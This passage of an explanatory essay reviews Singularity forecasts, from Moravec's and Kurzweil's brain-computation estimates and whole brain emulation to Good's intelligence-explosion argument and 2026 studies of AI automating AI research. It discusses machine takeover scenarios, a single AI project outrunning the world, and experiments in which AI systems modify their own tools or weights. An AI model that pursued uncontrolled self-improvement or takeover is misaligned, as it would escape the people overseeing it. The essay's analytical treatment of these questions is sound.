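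Ten years later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec compared weights instead of volumes. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams, about 1/75,000 of the brain's weight, which gave him 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to the same 100 million.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check could hardly have failed.

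A critic on the educational website Serendip Studio objected that Moravec had counted the instructions for only one of the retina's many tasks. The objection is fair, because Moravec compared part of the retina's output with all of its processing tissue. The critic's own figure is less convincing because it assumes that many neurons can send a million signals a second, when the limit is closer to a thousand.

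The estimate also depends on the method of scaling up. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second is his estimate of what efficient programs would need to do the same job as the brain's neurons, taken in groups of about a thousand. Someone would still have to find those programs. Moravec conceded that the figure was probably too low for simulating real neurons, since it gives each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second.

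### Counting synapses

Another common method counts synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If a brain has 10^15 synapses, each handles ten signals per second, and each signal takes one calculation, the brain does

10^15 × 10 = 10^16 calculations per second.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

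10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many connections as the other calculation did, working twenty times as fast, so the two results confirm each other less than they seem to. Both calculations also treat a synapse as a very simple device, and some neuroscientists doubted that synapses are so simple.

Kurzweil's 2005 book added estimates that resemble Moravec's. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that located and identified sounds much as human hearing does. It needed about 10^11 calculations per second (cps), and the brain regions it imitated held at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which suggested 10^14 cps for the whole brain. A similar calculation for the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, gave 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be safe. He thought uploading a particular person would take about 10^19, because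 the computer would have to reproduce that person's neural connections in detail.

### Why a wrong estimate hardly moves the date

This spread did not trouble Kurzweil. He wrote that changing the estimate "by orders of magnitude" would shift his dates by relatively few years. Suppose the brain really needs E times as much computing as the estimate, and price-performance doubles every D years. The hardware then arrives late by

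delay = D × log2(E).

| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Delay if D = 1 year | Delay if D = 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 6 years |
| 100 | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10,000 | 13 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 38 years |

Moravec's own forecasts followed this pattern. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 instructions per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold and cut the price tenfold, which made the target a hundred times harder. But computers had begun to improve faster, and his new date was about 2030.

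Advocates could reasonably conclude that arguing over the brain's exact capacity was pointless, but the delay in the formula also depends on the doubling time. If price-performance stops growing, even a tenfold underestimate of that capacity would mean the hardware never arrives. A delay of 20 to 38 years is also longer than the sixteen years Kurzweil allowed between human-level AI and the Singularity.

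The formula also covers only hardware. The Nvidia graphics card of 2025 performs about 10^14 standard operations per second, Moravec's figure for a whole brain, but that speed alone doesn't make it think like a person. Kurzweil agreed that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient".

Moravec expected better programs to follow faster hardware because they had done so before. When ordinary computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. But the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* suggested that the missing idea might come when enough processing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. In that case, forecasters could infer little from hardware prices about when human-level AI would arrive.

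Kurzweil also used his brain estimate to date the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Ten billion people at 10^16 cps each have a combined capacity of 10^26 cps. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 cps and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10^26 cps, equal to humanity's total. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps, so a year's new machines would have a billion times humanity's capacity.

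Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings. Fitting them into ten or fifteen years would require price-performance to double every four to six months. That is faster than any rate in Kurzweil's data, and faster than the eight-month doubling time his 2001 formula gives for 2045.

### Kurzweil's plan for the software

Kurzweil thought the best source of software was the brain itself, a working example that anyone could inspect and that was "not (yet) copyrighted". The most immediate method was to freeze the brain of someone who had just died, or was about to, and image it one very thin slice at a time. Scanners outside the skull could already examine living people, but not in enough detail. He therefore expected the best scans to come from inside the brain, where by 2030 billions of nanobots would travel through the capillaries, record the neurons and connections they passed, and send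 the results by radio to outside computers.

Engineers could use such scans to work out what each region of the brain does, then write efficient programs to do the same. Kurzweil gave Watts's hearing software as an example. He reported that such programs needed about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons they imitated could theoretically do.

Kurzweil thought copying the brain was manageable because its initial design is compact. A full description of an adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the human genome holds about a billion, or about 100 million without its repetitions, which he compared to the size of Microsoft Word. He estimated that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex, which is consistent with the figure for an adult brain (10^8 × 10^7 = 10^15 bytes).

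The biologist PZ Myers attacked this argument after Kurzweil spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) discusses the dispute. Myers objected that the genome specifies proteins and is not a program for a brain, which develops only as those proteins interact in growing tissue. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to deduce the brain from the genome, and had cited its size only to show how much design there was to discover. The genome's size is a valid limit on the quantity of information, but it doesn't show that the information is easy to decipher, especially when only a developing embryo can use it.

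Kurzweil also wanted to use the scans for uploading, in which a computer would re-create one person's brain, including its memories, from a record of every connection and chemical concentration. He thought this required understanding local processes in the brain, but not everything the brain does at a higher level. To support the idea that electronics could replace neurons, he cited an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected artificial neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-living one. That circuit was small, however, while Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain in the 2020s.

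Kurzweil recognised that a perfect copy might not help the original person. If someone scanned him in his sleep and started up the copy, the original Kurzweil would still be there and would have no reason to agree that he was no longer needed. If surgeons instead replaced his neurons a few at a time with electronic equivalents, he would feel like the same man throughout, although the end result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original. The merger with machines that he predicted for the 2030s is closer to this gradual replacement, because people would go on living while the artificial part of their minds took over more of the thinking.

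### Copying a brain without understanding it

The most careful plan for uploading was *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It drew on a workshop the institute held in May 2007 with experts on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces only a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. An emulation need not behave exactly like the original. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences can grow until two almost identical systems behave differently. But a living brain works despite a good deal of random noise, and they suggested that an emulation could be good enough if its errors were smaller than that noise.

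Their central hypothesis is that engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. The engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would scan the brain, then use software to trace cells and synapses through the images. A computer would run the resulting model with a simulated body and surroundings.

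The computing power required depends greatly on how detailed the model must be. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches would take 10^22, and adding the neuron's chemistry would take 10^25. By the formula above, going from the simplest of these models to the most detailed would delay the hardware by 23 to 44 years.

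Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft. They also adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that designers of a theoretical technology should list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to test them. This makes their work easier to criticise than Kurzweil's timetable, in which he moves from scans to working models without saying what result would show that the plan had failed.

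The neuroscientist Henry Markram was much bolder. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer. By the end of 2007 his team had built a model of a small column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons. In 2009 he told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years. A human brain has more than eight million times as many neurons as his column. The team had also built the column from measurements of many rats, so it represented a typical piece of cortex and could not be checked against the behaviour of any one animal.

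### What a scan might miss

John Horgan presented neuroscientists' doubts about copying the brain in his essay for the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report. They still did not know the neural code. Discover's *The Myth of Mind Control* describes this code as the rules that turn electrical pulses in the brain into perceptions, memories and decisions, and compares it to software. Neurons might carry information in how often they fire, in the precise timing of their pulses, or in patterns across large groups. A map of the connections would look the same in each case. One contributor to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) was cautiously optimistic that scientists would decipher the code within a few decades, roughly the time Kurzweil had allowed for copying the brain.

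Horgan also reported that some computation may happen inside the neuron, below the level of the synapse. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed networks five to eight layers deep to do it well, which gives an idea of how much a single neuron can do.

If neurons do a thousand times as much computing as Kurzweil assumed, his hardware dates would be 10 to 19 years later. The problem for his scanning plan is more serious, because the scan would have to record whatever inside the neuron does the extra computing, and that may not show up in an image of the neuron's shape.

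### Robots the size of blood cells

Kurzweil used extrapolation to predict when nanobots would arrive, as he had for computers. He wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a machine one millimetre across in 2001 would be about 7 micrometres across in 2030, roughly the width of a red blood cell.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought such machines would not work if engineers simply shrank familiar designs. The Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* reports on his essay for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue. According to the essay's subtitle, medical nanobots would be "more bio than bot". Jones mainly criticized the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed tiny machines with rigid, diamond-like parts.

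Jones had already explained the physics in *The future of nanotechnology*, in Physics World. For a nanoscale machine, water is so thick that the machine stops moving as soon as it stops pushing. Constant collisions with water molecules make its parts shake and bend, and strong surface forces make them stick together. Living cells make use of these conditions. Their soft proteins produce motion by changing shape, and random collisions move molecules around without pipes.

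Drexler drew the opposite lesson from biology, arguing that if evolution could do so well with soft materials and random design, engineers with better materials ought to do much better. Jones thought soft materials were better in warm water. He accepted that rigid nanomachines might be feasible in theory, but considered them an impractical route. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied that Jones's problems were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* noted how little work anyone had done since 2008 to settle the question. That neglect makes a date of 2030 hard to defend, whoever is right about the physics.

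The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a milder view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might have nanobots and uploaded brains in a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. Progress since then has been slow by Kurzweil's standard. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described light-powered robots with onboard computers. The robots measured about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, far too big to pass through a capillary.

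### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a critique of the software step in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that, to write software for human-level AI, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

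They used the term "complexity brake" for the obstacle to understanding the brain. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation, so the subject gets harder as researchers learn more. Kurzweil's prediction depended on neuroscience accelerating, but they expected it to slow down.

Allen and Greaves thought that copying a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their comparison with a bird. A programmer with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. Allen and Greaves were also sceptical about building AI from scratch, because the AI programs of 2011 performed well on narrow tasks but failed outside them.

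Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be as varied as they claimed, because the genome is too small to specify trillions of unique circuits. The cerebellum repeats one basic arrangement of neurons billions of times, and he thought the cortex was repetitive too. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

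The production-planning example is weaker evidence than it seems, because mathematicians could state that problem exactly before they began to speed up the solution, and nobody can yet say exactly what the cortex computes. The argument from repetition is better, because if the cortex does repeat a basic circuit, researchers who understood one copy would know a good deal about the rest. They would still have to find out what experience had stored in each copy.

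In the same reply, Kurzweil said he did not intend to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it, but others were willing to try. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model systems they don't understand, so the complexity brake need not matter. Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same assumption about the brain, and researchers have since been able to test it in small animals.

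### Brain maps in the 2020s

In 2008, when IEEE Spectrum reported on a new effort to map the human brain, scientists had a complete wiring diagram of only one adult animal's nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues had published the diagram in 1986.

Mapping has since become much faster. In 2015, Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard reconstructed every cell part and synapse in 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex. In 2024, his laboratory and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, more than 600,000 times that volume. That same year, the FlyWire consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses.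 The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the neurons while the mouse was alive.

This is the kind of growth Kurzweil expected from scanning, but a human brain is still about 1.5 million times as large as the biggest of these samples. The images of the human sample took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives. Software also makes mistakes when it traces neurons through the images, and scientists and volunteers spent roughly 33 person-years correcting the map of the fly.

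Working simulations of nervous systems have come much more slowly than maps of them. Forty years after White's diagram, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how chemicals released nearby change its effect. This is good evidence for Allen and Greaves's point about anatomy.

Research on the fruit fly offers some support for the other side. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the wiring of the fly's brain and the transmitter that each neuron probably uses. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They did not need to know in advance how the feeding circuit worked. However, the model treats all neurons as nearly identical and does not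 learn.

Larger simulations exist, but they do not copy particular animals. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, and its Japanese partners announced a model of an entire mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from general data about mouse brains and ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer. Markram's ten years ended in 2019. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

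Even a complete copy of a brain would be hard to check. A reader of Freethought Blogs' *Reconstructing a brain* (2015) pointed out that a brain's behaviour depends on outside stimuli, so a fair test would require a record of them. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had included a simulated body and environment, which would also have to be accurate. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, aims to publish a heavily revised version of the roadmap.

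### Training instead of copying

Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 differently, by training large neural networks on huge collections of text, images and computer code, then training them further on tasks where people or programs could score the results. The artificial neurons are loosely modelled on real ones, but their connections come from training rather than a brain scan. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the billions of numbers that represent those connections.

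Kurzweil had mentioned this possibility in 2001. He imagined neural networks reading all of the world's literature, and predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. But he considered reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route. Moravec's 1998 paper came closer to what happened. He expected manufacturers to train a program on large sets of examples using big computers at the factory, then copy the finished program into many cheaper machines.

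Allen and Greaves had discounted building AI from scratch, the approach that worked best. Their complexity brake may still describe neuroscience accurately, but AI developers have made progress without waiting for neuroscience and without fully understanding their own networks. This progress helps uploading much less, because a network trained on millions of people's writing does not contain any one person's memories. Preserving those would still require a scan of that person's brain.

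## Self-improving machines and the question of a sudden takeoff

For the Singularity to happen, machines would have to reach human-level abilities and progress would then have to speed up sharply. Most singularitarians expected this acceleration because the machines would design their own successors, an idea that goes back to Good's argument of 1965.

### Good's argument

Good broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and worked with some of the first electronic computers there. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, traces Good's paper to his interest in neural networks. In 1960 IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. He thought such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine, and two years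 later he gave the first of the talks he based the paper on.

His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each gain in intelligence makes the next gain at least as easy.
5. Intelligence therefore grows explosively and leaves people far behind.

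Good's famous paragraph omits only the fourth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The first ultraintelligent machine might design a slightly better successor, which might need a century to find the next improvement. Whether an explosion follows depends on how hard the later improvements are, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen.

Good came closest to defending the fourth step in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had joked that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine "at double the cost". This assumes that going from human ability to far beyond it costs no more than reaching human ability.

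Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who quote the line often leave out the condition. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he still expected an intelligence explosion, but he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. He wrote this in a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers.

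### How one loop can have three outcomes

Suppose engineers take 12 months to build a machine that designs machines twice as fast as they do, and then hand the job over to it. Each new machine is again twice as fast a designer as the last. If h is the amount of work a doubling needs compared with the one before, then

time for the nth doubling = 12 × (h/2)^(n − 1) months.

| Work compared with the previous doubling (h) | First five doublings, in months | Total | Outcome |
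|---|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 23 months | Explosion within 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 37 months | Explosion within 48 months |
| Twice as much (2) | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much (3) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 13 years | Slowdown |

In the first two rows, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, though a real process would hit some physical limit before then. As in the second row, an explosion can happen even when improvements keep getting harder, as long as the designers improve faster than the work grows. When h is exactly 2, each gain is as easy for the new machine as the last was for its predecessor. Good's fourth step then holds and people still fall behind, but progress does not accelerate.

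Observers could not tell from early results which outcome was coming, because the first five doublings would look fairly regular either way. With h at 1.9, they take 54 months and the process runs away after 20 years. With h at 2.1, they take 66 months and the process gradually slows. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. In that model, a system can pass the threshold before it visibly accelerates, and it can also progress rapidly without passing the threshold.

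Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition in quantities that researchers could measure. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. With the number of researchers and the supply of computing fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

s + (c × r) > 1.

Here s is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when existing algorithms are 1 percent more efficient. It captures the effect of past discoveries on later ones, apart from any help from AI. The second term, c × r, represents the loop Good described. c measures how much discovery speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and r measures how much AI's capabilities rise as algorithms become more efficient. If s were 0.4, for example, c × r would have to exceed 0.6.

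In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, so companies have needed more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or other constraints to prevent a runaway in AI too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI could in effect enlarge the research workforce, which would then build still better AI. This difference from agriculture, where better crops do not produce more plant breeders, helps Good's case. The paper calls the evidence for this mechanism "preliminary and sometimes mixed".

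### What people expected around 2008

In his introduction to the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report, Zorpette described a sudden takeoff in which superintelligent machines would produce still smarter ones, with each generation taking "weeks or days rather than decades or years". In the first row of the table, the seventh doubling takes less than six days. Vinge had gone further in 1993, writing that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and mentioning a Greg Bear story in which the main changes take a few hours.

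Kurzweil's merger of people and machines is closer to the third row, because he expected the machine part of a person's intelligence to double every year. People would be part of the loop. In the *Spectrum* report he described how studying the brain helps engineers build AI, while AI extends the intelligence of the people who use it. In this version, no separate machine suddenly leaves everyone behind.

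The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, proposed a third version that did not depend on Good's fourth step. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that the world economy had already gone through at least two singularities, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. After each one, growth settled at a much faster rate.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time |
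|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Human population | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | Farming population and world output | About 900 years |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years |
| The next era | World output | "A week to a month" |

Hanson got the last figure by assuming that the next speed-up would be about as large as the previous two, between 60-fold and 250-fold. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives 13 weeks and 3 weeks, so his assumption implies a somewhat slower economy than he described. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. Two years after that, output might have grown a millionfold.

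Hanson found little sign that growth or innovation had recently sped up. World output had grown fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no particular technology had affected the figures much. He therefore rejected Kurzweil's main evidence for a singularity, though he still believed one was coming. He argued that growth was steady because improving any one part of a large system has little effect on the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the American economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect almost everything.

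Hanson compared jobs to land and machines to a rising sea. For centuries the water had risen slowly, and people had moved to higher ground. But if many jobs needed about the same level of ability, a small further rise would flood them all at once. He expected this to happen with emulated brains, which could do roughly what people do. Factories could copy such workers much faster than families raise children, computing would keep getting cheaper, and more people and machines would be using and improving computers. The economy would then accelerate even if no machine became more intelligent than the person whose brain it copied.

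Two transitions are a small sample for predicting the size of a third, and Hanson admitted that historians do not really know why the Industrial Revolution happened. His forecast also depends on machines that can do most important mental tasks as well as people, which nobody has built yet. In the mid-2020s, world output was still growing by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

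In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate about how a takeoff would unfold. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and users and to spread through the economy. In his *Spectrum* article, Hanson mentioned people who imagined one machine going through a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and then taking over the world. He thought intelligence explosions were unlikely any time soon.

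### The engineers' replies

Rodney Brooks expected people to build intelligent machines eventually, but he objected to the idea that it would happen suddenly. The title of his keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit called the Singularity "a period, not an event", according to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007). In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (Brooks, 2008), he described machines growing more intelligent one generation at a time as companies invented, perfected and sold them, with the usual economic and social forces setting the pace.

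Brooks also argued that people would change while this happened. He told the 2007 audience that Parisians watching the first hot-air balloons could not have foreseen aircraft noise or crowded skies. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they imagine a superintelligent machine in today's world. He expected people to put robot technologies into their own heads and bodies, which would always keep them "a step ahead". Like Kurzweil, Brooks predicted a merger, but he thought it would be slow enough for society to adjust.

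The disagreement was not about exponential growth itself. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reports that Brooks applied an exponential trend to self-driving vehicles. In 1978 a robot cart took six hours to cover 20 metres, and by his account Stanley, the winner of a 2005 desert race, completed the course in about the same time. He calculated that the distance covered in that time had doubled every two years.

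Brooks's case for a gradual transition is weaker once machines do the designing. Companies bring out products as fast as their engineers can work, and the same economic forces would push them to use faster engineers if they could. Brooks also doesn't explain how people would stay ahead of machines that improved every few weeks, since they couldn't have surgery to upgrade their brains that often. His reassurance depends on the takeoff being slow, which is the point in dispute. He also compared an AI that emerges by accident to building a 747 in the back yard without meaning to. The comparison works against the idea that the Internet might become intelligent by accident, but engineers would build Good's first machine on purpose.

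Jeff Hawkins founded Palm Computing and later Numenta, a company that based its software on the human cortex. In a short statement printed in the report to which Zorpette and Horgan contributed, he predicted that machines designing ever more intelligent machines would "never" produce an exponential rise in intelligence in a short time. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so a better-designed machine would still have to learn. He also argued that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, all of which are limited. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) quotes his alternative, in which there is "no single godlike intelligent machine" but many kinds for different uses.

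The need for experience slows machines less than it slows people, because a company can train one machine and copy it. Hanson had expected firms to train a few machines intensively and make many copies of the best. Machines can also practise mathematics or programming very quickly when another program can check their answers. Hawkins's argument is stronger for tasks such as testing a drug or running a factory, where machines must wait for real-world results to gain experience.

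Hawkins's argument about resources holds for growth that goes on forever, but it doesn't show that growth will stop near the human level. Hawkins himself thought that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly. Better algorithms can also get the same result with fewer resources. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But researchers found those improvements by running large numbers of experiments on ever more chips, so Hawkins was partly right about the resources that discovery requires.

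The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers was less sure than either of them. In April 2006, Kuipers (2006), in *What about the Singularity?*, imagined that his laboratory finished a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and went off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. Electronic circuits work a million or more times faster than neurons. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, then by noon on Monday it would have had

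72 hours × 1,000,000 = about 8,200 years

to decide what to do next. Kuipers thought it would most likely have gone insane from boredom, which was why he did not worry much. But if it had found ways to educate itself and create companions, it might have reached a state that nobody could imagine.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory had computing power to spare. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for a brain, running a mind a million times faster than a person's would take 10^22 calculations per second. Researchers who had only just managed to build a human-level AI would probably have used most of their computing power to run it at all. The machine would also have had only 72 hours to run experiments during its 8,200 years of thinking. A mathematician might make a lot of progress, but a chemist would spend almost all that time waiting for results.

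### AI research by AI in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the routine work of AI development. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts Google's share of AI-written production code above 75 percent. It also reports that only 11.9 percent of the sets of code changes programmers submitted for approval involved little human interaction, so the share of code AI writes overstates how much of the work it does alone.

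Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) summarizes more informative figures that OpenAI published on 18 November. Between March and October, its AI agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Working alone, the agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 percent of those to launch runs and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement might come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

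This gradual but rapid climb fits Brooks's idea of the Singularity as a period better than Zorpette's timescale of weeks or days. It was also expensive, as Hawkins would have expected. At list prices, the average OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. At that monthly growth rate, the cost would rise more than 300-fold in a year.

Automating tasks matters to Good's argument only if it makes AI improve faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this at Anthropic over 11 weeks, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's conclusion that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI,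 which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had earlier reported seeing no sustained doubling of its pace, and METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of a doubling.

The estimate warrants caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that it removed the most useful evidence from the published version. METR itself attached "substantial uncertainty" to the 80 percent figure. But METR had been willing to criticize Anthropic in May, when it concluded that a risk report by the company did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe (METR, 2026).

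Even if the figure is right, working 1.9 times as fast would not in itself be an intelligence explosion. Better tools could speed up a laboratory once, after which it would continue at the new pace. An explosion would require each new generation of models to raise the pace again. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the following year, but judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

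Some smaller experiments come closer to testing this directly. In one, an AI system called AIDE² ran unattended for eight days, more than twice as long as Kuipers's imaginary weekend, and made seven successive improvements to itself. According to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on the same Chinese site, 虎嗅网, the improved versions did better on tasks they had not seen before. Nobody has shown that they were also better at making further improvements. AIDE² changed the software around a language model, such as its tools and memory, but not the model itself.

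In another experiment, researchers from six American universities gave a language model access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's score on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and three smaller models either changed nothing or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The work had not yet been peer reviewed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September review of the wider field, found that some systems could improve their own methods of improvement in limited settings, but that no study had established reliable acceleration.

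Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far the whole loop was from the threshold at which progress would accelerate by itself. To reach it, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They calculated that the actual gain had been about 9 percent per point since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, that gain multiplies research productivity by 2.4, while the threshold requires a factor of 4. They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and thought the loop had been getting stronger, so they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

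They also showed how a real acceleration could die out. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free. The total cost falls by half, but improving that process further can't reduce it again. Unless AI also started improving the other process, progress would slow down after what they call a growth spurt. Shortages of chips, electricity or good data could have the same effect, as could a continuing need for human judgement.

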